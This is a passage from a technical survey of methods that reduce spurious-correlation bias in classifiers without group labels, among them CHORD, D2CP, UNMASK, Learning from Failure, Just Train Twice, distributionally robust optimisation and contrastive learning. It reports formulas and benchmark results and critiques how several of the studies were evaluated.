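Pseudo-labels beat true labels in three of four cases, by up to 16 points. Barbano and colleagues suspect that the age labels are noisy, which would handicap EnD when age is the bias. This is plausible, since the advantage is smaller or absent when gender is the bias. But in each run, a quarter of the opposite set served as validation data, to which U-EnD fits its clusters. Its pseudo-labels therefore drew on photographs with the reverse correlation, which EnD used only to tune two weights. These experiments can't separate the effect of this extra data from that of noisy age labels.

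### Agreement between several feature spaces

GEORGE's success with pretrained features suggested that an attribute hidden in one network's features may be obvious in another's. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, published in November, with a method called CHORD. It uses the biased model, called the target model, together with several frozen networks pretrained for other purposes. For ResNet-50 image classifiers, it uses six of these networks, including CLIP and DINO. CHORD also creates another feature space by rescaling the target model's features to give more weight to directions with little variation.

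CHORD splits each class in two in every feature space, without k-means. Let $\mu_c$ be the average of class $c$ in that space. For each example, the method computes

$$d_i=\lVert z_i-\mu_{y_i}\rVert^2-\min_{c\neq y_i}\lVert z_i-\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

If $d_i$ is positive, the example lies closer to another class than to its own, and CHORD classifies it as an outlier. A typical outlier is a blond man whom the network places among the non-blond people. Mislabelled photographs and photographs of blond women in bad light are also typical outliers, but for reasons unrelated to gender.

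To tell such cases apart, CHORD tests every split in the target model's features. It multiplies each entry of $z$ by a factor that is the same for all examples, and learns the factors so that outliers and other members of a class both move towards the midpoint between their averages. Each class has its own midpoint, so this shrinks the entries in which the two subsets differ but tends to keep those that distinguish the classes. An outlier passes the test if it is nearest to its own class after the rescaling. For example, if removing the difference between men and women puts a blond man back among the blond people, his gender probably made him an outlier. CHORD then retrains only the last layer, on batches in which half the examples passed the test and the other half were never outliers. Examples confirmed in several feature spaces usually appear more often.

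The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply or contradict the other, and the bias attribute is the presence of negation words. CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, grouped by the demographic identities they mention. CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | CHORD | Group DRO (true labels) |
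|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.60 | 93.11 | 91.40 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.20 | 89.06 | 88.90 |
| MultiNLI | 68.12 | 75.25 | 77.70 |
| CivilComments | 57.06 | 80.52 | 69.90 |
| CheXpert | 31.21 | 71.43 | 74.50 |

Overall accuracy, however, fell from 95.60% to 90.78% on CelebA and from 89.78% to 81.62% on CheXpert. On the first four datasets, CHORD's average worst-group accuracy was 84.49%. Li and colleagues compare this with 82.01% for NSF, an earlier method that doesn't use bias labels, but their results also include a better one, Evidential Alignment, at 82.83%. CHORD therefore improves on the best earlier method by 1.7 points, and earlier work had already achieved most of the gain over the ordinary network.

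The additional feature spaces seem to contribute information. On CelebA, accuracy was 84.27% with the target model's features alone and 89.06% with all the feature spaces together. When Li and colleagues replaced the splits from all six pretrained networks with random ones of the same size, accuracy fell to 75.28%. When they scrambled the split from CLIP alone, worst-group accuracy dropped from 85.90% to 77.10% without the test in the target model's features, but only to 83.42% with it. So the test catches many bad guesses, but it can't compensate when the splits from all six networks are random.

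CHORD has an advantage over U-EnD in that it uses no bias labels, even for choosing when to stop. But Li and colleagues run the whole correction, including the retraining, on the validation split. In the standard Waterbirds data, this split has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background, according to Zhao and colleagues' counts. The last layer therefore learns from images in which background and bird are unrelated. A developer with only skewed data wouldn't have such a split, so the 93.11% is probably too optimistic for that case. CelebA's validation split is about as skewed as its training set, which makes the result there more convincing.

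Since the encoder stays frozen, CHORD does nothing about leakage from the biased model's original features.

### Concepts from an image generator

Clusters don't come with names, so it can be hard to tell what they have captured. D2CP, a method Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant to find recognisable attributes. It starts with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. An encoder reduces each image to a short list of numbers, called concepts, which the diffusion model uses to reconstruct the image. Zhao and colleagues rely on this setup to give different concepts different visual meanings. The general problem remains that unlabelled data can't determine the factors, but the diffusion model's architecture may favour useful ones.

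D2CP then looks for the concept that represents the bias. It trains a linear classifier to predict the task label from the concepts and keeps the examples that this classifier gets right most confidently. For each class $c$ and concept $k$, it averages the concept's feature vector over these examples to get $\bar E_{c,k}$, and computes the score

$$r_{c,k}=\big|\bar E_{c,k}\cdot\Delta W_k\big|,$$

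where $\Delta W_k$ is the difference between the classifier's weights for the two classes. Concepts with high scores in both classes count as bias concepts, and a threshold on them gives every image a pseudo-label.

This score does not distinguish a bias from the target, since a concept that encoded hair colour itself would predict blond hair even better than gender does. The method therefore requires the generator's concepts to capture gender more readily than hair colour, and on CelebA they apparently did. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the selected concept between two photographs, the generated face changed gender and kept most other details.

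D2CP's pseudo-labels were correct for 98.7% of blond women in the training set, but for only 50.3% of blond men, the group that most needs attention. Given the group sizes, about 70% of the roughly 1,000 blond people whom D2CP labels as male are men, which is far better than GEORGE's 14%.

For the final training, D2CP adds two sets of adjustable inputs to a frozen image model, creating a task branch and a bias branch. It removes from each branch's features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses. Both branches are trained with Group DRO on the inferred groups, along with a second set of guessed labels from XRM, an earlier method. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.80% on CelebA and 90.81% on Waterbirds.

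Zhao and colleagues also trained the two branches with random, mined and true bias labels, without XRM. Of all the experiments in this family, this one shows most directly how much the quality of the pseudo-labels affects performance. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent. The coloured-digit dataset used here has two classes and two colours, and about 1% of its images are bias-conflicting.

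| Dataset | Random labels | Labels from D2CP | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 68.51 | 88.71 | 89.81 |
| Waterbirds | 75.34 | 83.28 | 90.44 |
| Coloured digits | 0.0 | 88.41 | 92.75 |

On CelebA, labels that miss half of the blond men work almost as well as true ones. FairSplit, by contrast, lost all its benefit when 30% of the gender labels were wrong. One reason may be that Group DRO needs only some group in which blond men are common, while a penalty on statistical dependence needs the labels to be right everywhere. Another is that the errors aren't random. The blond men whom D2CP labels as women may well be those whose features in the network are most similar to women's, and the network may misclassify their hair color less often than that of other blond men.

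The same reservation applies to these numbers as to U-EnD's. Zhao and colleagues describe D2CP as fully group-unsupervised, but they report each run at the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and selecting that checkpoint requires true group labels.

### Rules for text that a person can read

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) writes suspected biases in text as rules instead of finding clusters. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains "never". Each pattern is a line of code that is true or false for any text, so it divides the data into texts that match and texts that don't.

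UNMASK checks the rules in two stages. First, a rule must be statistically associated with a task label in one part of the data and again in another. This shows only that the pattern exists in the data, so the second stage tests whether the trained classifier uses it. GPT-4o edits texts so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier relies on the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava inspected 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label.

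On MultiNLI, UNMASK selected ten rules, including word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second. A BERT classifier relied on nine of them and a RoBERTa classifier on six. One rule looks for "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. A match multiplies the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet neither classifier depended on this rule.

The rules can also define groups for debiasing. For each rule that passes, UNMASK balances the data across the rule's two values and the task labels, then retrains the last layer of the classifier. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with the same kind of retraining and human identity labels. The ten rules included tokens for six of the eight identities that define the test groups, but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search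 for the ten single words most associated with toxicity found only insults, and retraining with them gave 64.80%.

No single way of using the rules was best in every case. For MultiNLI, retraining the last layer was ineffective, and Ravuru and Srivastava got better results by training the classifier alongside a small model whose only input is the rules. This raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points to 64.99% on HANS, a test set designed so that word-overlap shortcuts fail.

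The edits also provide some protection against mistaking the target for a bias, which is a problem with clusters. On each of two sets of film reviews, the statistical stage selected ten rules, all about sentiment words, which correlate with the label because the task is about sentiment. Thirteen of the twenty rules matched enough texts for a test, and the classifier passed all thirteen tests. Its predictions hardly changed when an edit removed the word but kept the opinion, so UNMASK reported no shortcut.

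The protection is incomplete. One of the ten rules for CivilComments detects derogatory language, and the edits confirmed that both classifiers use it, at least in combination with the other rules. A classifier should use derogatory language, since it is arguably a large part of what makes a comment toxic. A developer can read the rule and delete it before retraining, which would be much harder with an unnamed cluster. UNMASK also can't capture biases that don't fit into a line of code, such as topic or style.

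## Reweighting examples that a biased model gets wrong

Clustering and text rules both need groups before the final training run. Another family of methods needs no groups and instead gives more weight to the examples that a biased model misclassifies. If a network has learned to classify blond people as women, it will misclassify many blond men, so giving those examples more weight should help correct the errors. This is simpler than clustering and often works well, but networks also misclassify photographs for reasons unrelated to gender.

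### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that networks learn shortcuts early in training. In one version of Colored MNIST, 99% of the training images were bias-aligned. A network trained on it to recognise digits was right 50.34% of the time when colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.41% after training on unbiased images. For a network trained to recognise colour, the corresponding figures were 99.97% and 100%. Colour can serve as a shortcut for shape because it is easier to learn, but the reverse does not hold. When a network did learn a shortcut, its loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to nearly zero, while its loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and started to fall only later.

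Their method, LfF, trains two networks side by side, a biased one $f_B$ and a debiased one $f_D$. The biased network minimises the generalized cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $\text{CE}(p)=-\ln p$. The gradients of the two losses differ by a single factor:

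$$\nabla\,\text{GCE}=p^q\,\nabla\,\text{CE}.$$

Suppose $q=0.7$, and the network gives the correct label a probability $p$ of 0.9 for one example and 0.01 for another. With ordinary cross-entropy, each example pushes up the score of its correct label with strength $1-p$, which is 0.10 for the easy example and 0.99 for the hard one. Multiplying by $p^q$, which is 0.93 for the easy example and 0.04 for the hard one, changes these strengths to 0.093 and 0.039. The network now learns more from the example it already gets right, which reinforces whatever pattern it learned first.

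The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but weights each example by its relative difficulty:

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}.$$

The table works this out for two photographs early in training, with invented probabilities.

| Photograph | Probability of "blond", biased network | Probability of "blond", debiased network | The two losses | Weight |
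|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 and 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Blond man | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.30 and 0.92 | 0.72 |

The blond man gets 5.7 times the weight of the blond woman, although the algorithm never sees a gender label.

On the coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy from 50.34% to 74.01%. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.90%, so the whole gain depended on making that network more biased than ordinary training would. A network trained with cross-entropy also learns some shapes, which makes its mistakes less informative. When 99.5% of the images were bias-aligned, LfF reached 63.39%, an ordinary network reached 35.34%, and Group DRO, which used true bias labels, reached 59.67%.

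They also collected photographs of six actions. In the training data, each action takes place in one typical setting, such as climbing on rock walls. When the actions took place in other settings, an ordinary network recognised 51.85% of them and LfF recognised 62.98%.

LfF can fail badly when a dataset has two biases. *Bias In, Bias Out?* includes results for digits with one background colour on the left and another on the right. An ordinary network relied mainly on the left colour. Its accuracy was 97.2% when only the right colour was misleading and 30.3% when only the left one was. With LfF, these figures were 4.7% and 98.6%, so the network had apparently switched to relying on the right colour. Unbiased accuracy fell from 58.2% to 52.0%.

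### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned the same idea into a simpler procedure, JTT, which trains the two networks one after the other:

1. Train an ordinary network for $T$ epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
2. Train a new network in the ordinary way on data that contain every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

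The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\hat y_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\hat y_i,y_i).$$

The first run has to be short or heavily regularised, because $E$ could otherwise be empty. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ using group labels in the validation set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | LfF | JTT | Group DRO (true labels) |
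|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between the ordinary network and Group DRO. Overall accuracy fell on all four datasets, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

Liu and colleagues then used the true group labels to check which groups the error sets contained. The CelebA error set included 94.7% of the blond men in the training data, but they made up only 9.4% of the set. Blond women make up about 14% of the training data and were 5.42 times as common in the error set, so they must have been roughly three quarters of it. They are bias-aligned, so gender can't explain why the network misclassified them. Liu and colleagues suspect it did so because blond hair is rare.

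Because of this, blond men can never exceed about 9.4% of the resampled data, however large $\lambda$ is. That is still ten times their original share of 0.9%, and the blond women in the error set do no harm because they help balance the classes. On Waterbirds, removing all waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. So JTT works partly by correcting class imbalance, and a developer already has the class labels needed to do that. Liu and colleagues report that on CivilComments, balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as Group DRO.

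The particular examples in the error set seem to matter little. When Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Training the second network on more waterbirds on land apparently helps regardless of which images are used.

Keeping the set fixed once the first network has produced it also helps. In a variant that updated the set with the second network's errors, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10. Liu and colleagues do not establish why. Waterbirds on land may drop out of the set as soon as the network learns them, and the network may then start to forget them.

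### Protecting every group above a minimum size

Fairness researchers came to use high loss as a signal while working on a different problem. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services such as speech recognition, where people with a minority accent get worse results and may stop using the product. The next version is then trained on data from even fewer of them and works even worse for them. The company may not know anyone's accent, so it can't measure each group's loss.

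Training can bound the loss of the worst group even without group labels. Suppose every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The average loss in any group then can't exceed the average loss over the $\alpha$ share of examples with the highest loss, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Keeping the CVaR low therefore keeps the average loss low in every group of at least that size, including groups that nobody has thought of.

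Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version of this idea. They minimise the worst average loss over all distributions $Q$ that are close to the data distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell],\qquad D(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_P\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2\right].$$

This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) without groups. To see why it covers a hidden group, let $Q$ be the distribution of that group alone. If the group has share $\alpha$ and doesn't overlap with the others, $Q$ multiplies the weight of its members by $1/\alpha$ and gives everyone else zero weight. Its distance from $P$ is then

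$$\alpha\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)^2+(1-\alpha)=\frac1\alpha-1.$$

For a group with a 20% share, this distance is 4, so any radius $r\ge4$ includes the group. Overlap with other groups only reduces the distance. Hashimoto and colleagues set $r=(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 16 here, more than enough.

The inner maximum has an equivalent form that is easier to train with:

$$\min_{\eta}\ C\sqrt{\mathbb E_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2\big]}+\eta.$$

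The constant $C$ depends on the smallest group share. Examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds $\eta$.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. They collected 1,000 responses from people who had typed tweets with the help of different models, and simulated how the user base would change over time. Compared with ordinary training, DRO raised the minority users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of them who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85.

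The guarantee covers so many possible groups that it can do little for the one that matters. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, CVaR training had a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, well below JTT. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the highest-loss examples varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with 19% in JTT's fixed error set. Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, because the minorities it protects may differ from the demographic groups known to suffer discrimination.

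### Errors that form a pattern

Adversarially reweighted learning, or ARL, narrows down which groups count. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a classifier together with an adversary $f$ that sees the inputs and the task label of each example and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Example $i$ gets the weight

$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)},$$

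where $n$ is the number of examples. The adversary learns to raise the weighted loss and the classifier learns to lower it. Because of the added 1, no example ever drops out of training.

Lahoti and colleagues used a linear adversary in their experiments, so it could raise the weights of a whole region, such as people with low values of some column and a positive label, but could not pick out scattered individuals. They expect this to help hidden groups because membership in such groups is often correlated with the observed columns. ARL depends on this correlation, which is also why deleting a sensitive attribute is useless.

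They removed race and sex from three datasets and chose all settings by overall performance, so they used no group labels before the final test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows the lowest AUC in any protected group. They also tuned DRO for overall AUC.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | DRO | ARL |
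|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains on Adult and LSAC are small, although AUC in the smallest group on Adult rose from 0.875 to 0.942. On COMPAS, ARL did slightly worse than no treatment. Lahoti and colleagues point out that a linear model predicted race from the remaining data with an accuracy of only 0.61 on COMPAS, compared with 0.90 on Adult and 0.94 on LSAC. They also blame noisy labels.

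Chai, Jang and Wang (2022), in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*, showed that distillation can also act as error-based reweighting. In distillation, a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network outputs, in place of the recorded labels. Let $t$ be the teacher's probability for the recorded label and $p$ the student's. The student's gradient is then the ordinary gradient multiplied by

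$$\frac{t-p}{1-p}.$$

If $t=0.8$, this factor is 0.78 when the student gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, and 0.5 when it gives the label 0.6. The student therefore learns relatively more from its mistakes than it would in ordinary training. The factor can also reach zero or turn negative if the teacher gives a recorded label a low probability, so a good teacher could keep the student from learning wrong labels. A teacher that has memorised its training set can't do this, because it has learned the wrong labels too.

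### Better accuracy without parity

DRO and ARL share an aim that Hashimoto and colleagues and Lahoti and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. With $U_s(h)$ for the benefit that model $h$ brings to group $s$, measured for example by accuracy, the aim is

$$\max_h\ \min_s\ U_s(h).$$

This max-min aim allows differences between groups, as long as removing them would not help the worst-off group. It also sets no requirement for how often each group gets a favourable decision. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for something, and 60 in group A and 20 in group B deserve it.

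| | Ordinary model, A | Ordinary model, B | Reweighted model, A | Reweighted model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving people accepted | 57 of 60 | 10 of 20 | 54 of 60 | 16 of 20 |
| Undeserving people accepted | 2 of 40 | 20 of 80 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate | 59% | 30% | 58% | 22% |

Reweighting raises worst-group accuracy from 70% to 90%, a clear success by the max-min standard. But the parity gap grows from 29 to 36 percentage points, because many of the errors that reweighting removes were undeserved acceptances in group B.

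Narrowing the gap in error rates between groups can hurt the worst-off group, though it doesn't always. Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with MinDiff, which uses labels for race and sex to bring the groups' false positive rates closer together. On Adult, the lowest AUC in any group was 0.835 with MinDiff, compared with 0.867 for the untreated model. On LSAC, the lowest AUC was slightly higher with MinDiff (0.805) than with ARL (0.798).

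### Subnetworks and shallow layers

Recent methods combine the idea that networks learn shortcuts early with changes to the network itself. *Bias In, Bias Out?* presented one such method, BISE, in March 2026. BISE leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and learns which neurons or filters to switch off. It gives each neuron or filter $i$ an adjustable number $m_i$ and keeps that unit's output only if $m_i\ge0$. It learns these numbers by minimising a classification loss that weights each group in inverse proportion to its size, plus a penalty on how well a separate classifier can predict the bias attribute from the representation.

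Most of BISE's improvement over the original network comes from reweighting. On coloured digits with 99% bias-aligned images and true bias labels, BISE reached 96.1%. It reached 96.0% without the penalty and 91.1% without the reweighting, compared with 88.9% for the original network.

The unsupervised version of BISE treats an example as bias-conflicting if a second network, trained for only one epoch, misclassifies it. In effect, it starts from the same kind of error set as JTT. On CelebA, accuracy on unbiased test data rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, and the mask removed about two thirds of the network's parameters. Without validation data to choose the best mask, accuracy was 85.1%. Both results are averages over the three best random seeds, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

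The method depends on the original network containing a less biased subnetwork, which isn't guaranteed. On a set of corrupted photographs with 99% bias-aligned images, the subnetwork's accuracy averaged 23.14% even with true bias labels, below the original network's 26.89%. Further training with the reweighted loss raised it to 42.44%.

Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, in *Debiasify*, avoid reweighting altogether, since outliers and noisy images can distort the clusters on which some weights depend. They found that a linear classifier could usually recover gender more easily from the shallow layers of a hair-colour network, which process the image first, than from the deep ones. Debiasify therefore clusters each class by its shallow features. It then trains the network to make the shallow features of every cluster resemble the deep features of the whole class, as measured by the maximum mean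 discrepancy:

$$\sum_y\sum_k \text{MMD}^2\big(P_y^{\text{deep}},\,P_{y,k}^{\text{shallow}}\big).$$

If one cluster contains mostly blond men and another mostly blond women, both clusters move towards the same target, so the difference between them shrinks. A classifier attached to the shallow layer also learns the task and has to agree with the final classifier.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | Debiasify without the alignment term | Debiasify | Group DRO (true labels) |
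|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.34 | 83.29 | 87.76 | 85.27 |
| Skin lesions, by skin tone | 36.73 | 46.54 | 59.18 | 56.12 |
| CelebA, necklace | 2.72 | 56.36 | 60.98 | 24.34 |
| CelebA, double chin | 21.33 | 69.85 | 78.69 | 72.94 |

The alignment term is the central idea, but on three of the four tasks most of the improvement remains without it. The additional classifier, or some other difference in training, must account for that remaining improvement. Another CelebA result is impossible as printed, because the worst-group accuracy for brown hair (88.10%) is higher than the average over all groups (86.20%). I would therefore treat the exact CelebA figures with caution. The skin lesion results are more interesting, because alignment contributes more than half of the gain there and the bias matters in medicine.

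### Wrong labels and hard examples

The main objection to these methods is that a high loss alone doesn't distinguish a blond man from a dark-haired woman mislabelled "blond". Nam and colleagues themselves compare bias-conflicting examples to randomly labelled ones, since networks learn both late. Zhang and Sabuncu introduced the generalized cross-entropy loss in 2018 for training networks on data with wrong labels, because it keeps a network from fitting examples that contradict the general pattern. LfF uses the same property to keep the biased network from fitting blond men.

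Reweighting can turn a small share of wrong labels into a large one. Suppose a yes-or-no task has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are bias-conflicting, and 2% of the labels are wrong in both kinds of example. A first network that relies entirely on the bias will misclassify 98 correctly labelled bias-conflicting examples and 198 mislabelled bias-aligned ones. Only a third of this error set consists of the bias-conflicting examples the developer was looking for. If the second training run repeats each of these 296 errors 50 times, its data will contain 24,504 examples, about 40% of them with wrong labels.

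Lahoti and colleagues tested this on Adult by randomly flipping a growing share of the training labels. They set DRO to protect any group that makes up at least 20% of the data. With up to 20% of the labels flipped, ARL and DRO performed almost equally well for women. Beyond that, DRO became much worse, as one would expect, because wrong labels alone could then make up the entire worst-off 20%. ARL also got worse, but by less. Randomly flipped labels are scattered across the data, so a linear adversary can't single them out, though an adversary with more capacity might.

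That protection works only for random mistakes. If annotators mislabel one kind of person more often than others, the errors form a region that the adversary will find. Hashimoto and colleagues raised a similar concern, that an attacker could create a group of high-loss examples that looks like a minority. They left open whether any method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to such data.

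The exchange of examples on Waterbirds suggests a way to reduce the problem. If any waterbird on land is as useful as the ones that the first network misclassified, a developer could discard the most suspicious examples in the error set with little loss. It is hard to do this without also discarding most of the group. One such filter is CHORD's check of whether removing a shared difference brings an outlier back to its class.

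Correctly labelled examples can also be misleading, because some are simply hard. A blurred photograph of a blond woman may have a high loss too. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tackle this by measuring two kinds of difficulty separately. They first train a biased network $f_s$. After each epoch, an example with loss $\ell$ gets the weight $e^{-\ell/m}$, where $m$ is the median loss, so the network concentrates on whatever it finds easy. They then freeze $f_s$ and train a second network $f_c$ on the combined score

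$$f_c(x)+\log f_s(x).$$

Suppose $f_c$ still gives every label the same score. If $f_s$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the combined prediction is already good, and the gradient on $f_c$'s score for that label has a magnitude of only 0.05. If the probability is 0.1, the magnitude is 0.9. The second network therefore learns mostly what the shortcut can't predict. An example's average loss under $f_s$ during training measures how hard its shortcut is, and its average loss under $f_c$ measures how hard the task itself is. These averages can serve as a substitute for memorisation scores, which take more compute and estimate how much a model has to memorise an individual example.

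The method then selects a small part of the data for ordinary training. It first draws from the examples with a high shortcut loss. It fills any remaining places with other examples, choosing a range of task difficulties if the selection is small and the easiest examples if it is large. Fazla and Hashemi compared this with selecting the examples with the highest EL2N, a common single score that measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the true label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are also image datasets with shortcuts.

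| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with balanced classes | 81.15 | 56.61 | 73.15 | 66.00 |
| Random 10% | 62.15 | 1.82 | 65.97 | 51.07 |
| 10% with the highest EL2N score | 88.13 | 52.67 | 35.19 | 28.53 |
| 10% selected with two scores | 91.91 | 83.37 | 79.40 | 84.27 |

Training on the hardest examples works far better than training on random ones for Waterbirds and the coloured digits, but much worse for MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. This is strong evidence that a high error doesn't mean the same thing in every dataset, and that a method tested only on Waterbirds may look more reliable than it is. The two-score selection did well on all four datasets without group labels, although average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.97% to 92.83%.

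Using two scores still doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels. A photograph of a landbird on land that someone has labelled "waterbird" has a high loss under the biased network, just like one of a real waterbird on land. The method draws from these examples at random, regardless of their task difficulty, so it is as likely to select the mislabelled photograph as the correctly labelled one.

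## Learning less biased representations without task labels

Methods that reweight errors need task labels, because an error can be identified only if somebody has recorded the right answer. Methods that cluster the features of a biased classifier need them too. But many developers first train an encoder on a large unlabelled collection and later fit a small classifier to its output, often for a task they hadn't planned. While they train the encoder, there are no classification errors to reveal a bias. Researchers have mostly responded by using other information: a few task labels, the identity of the person in each recording, or words for the attribute.

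### Contrastive learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task that requires no human labels. In contrastive learning, the task is to match two altered versions of the same image. The algorithm draws $n$ images and randomly crops, flips, recolours or blurs each of them twice, which produces $2n$ views. For a view with representation $z_i$, the other view of the same image is the positive, $z_i^+$, and the views of all other images are negatives. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

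$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The loss is low when $z_i$ is close to its positive and far from the negatives. After training, the developer usually freezes the encoder and fits a linear classifier to its output using task labels.

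The loss rewards any property that distinguishes an image from the others and survives the alterations. A rough calculation shows why gender can win over hair colour. Suppose an encoder gives the same vector to everyone who shares a property and very different vectors to everyone else. At a low temperature, the loss for a view is then about the logarithm of the number of views that share its value. If half the people are men, encoding gender lowers the average loss by $\ln 2\approx0.69$. About 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so encoding blondness lowers it by only

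$$-0.15\ln0.15-0.85\ln0.85\approx0.42.$$

If the representation already contains gender, adding hair colour lowers the loss by just 0.34, because gender partly predicts hair colour. Random colour changes reduce this benefit further, since the two views of one person may have different hair colours.

Another problem is that some negatives belong to the same class. Two blond people, for example, count as negatives for each other, which makes them a **false negative** pair. For a non-blond person in CelebA, about 85% of the negatives are false. The loss also pushes the most similar negatives away hardest. At $\tau=0.1$, it pushes a negative with similarity 0.8 about 400 times as hard as one with similarity 0.2. Once the encoder has separated men from women, the loss mostly pushes apart people of the same gender who look alike, many of whom have the same hair colour.

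False negatives can't fully explain the bias, because methods without negatives are biased too. SimSiam only pulls two views of the same image together, and avoids mapping every image to the same point by passing gradients through one branch at a time. *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) compared it with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on recognising gender in UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with age as the bias attribute. Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples was 28.2% with SimSiam and 36.4% with SimCLR.

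An audit of self-supervised encoders also found strong traces of demographic attributes. In *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026) trace each representation to the training examples that influence it most, then check which properties those examples share with the input. On a million-row version of the Adult census data, gender and relationship status scored far above education and occupation. However, the score probably favours yes-or-no columns, because it compares the influential examples' agreement with that of randomly chosen people, who already agree closely on finely graded columns such as years of schooling.

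The audit of FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, doesn't have this problem. For Black faces, the most influential training example was another Black face 77% of the time. For Indian faces, it was another Indian face only 30% of the time, a Middle Eastern face 23% and a Latino face 22%. A classifier built on this encoder could therefore have trouble treating these groups separately, even if its developer wanted it to.

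### Augmentations that obscure the target

The random alterations, called augmentations, determine which properties the encoder can use. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, analyse their effect with a graph that connects two views more strongly the more often augmentation produces both from the same image. Take four equally large groups defined by gender and hair colour. Let $\rho$ be the connection within a group, $w_b$ the connection between groups that share only gender, $w_y$ between groups that share only hair colour, and $\gamma$ between groups that share neither. A simplified contrastive loss then looks for vectors whose inner products reproduce these connections as closely as possible. The solution has one direction for gender and one for hair colour, with strengths

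$$\lambda_b=\rho+w_b-w_y-\gamma,\qquad \lambda_y=\rho+w_y-w_b-\gamma.$$

(The paper swaps the symbols for $w_b$ and $w_y$ between its definition and its proof. These formulas use one meaning throughout.)

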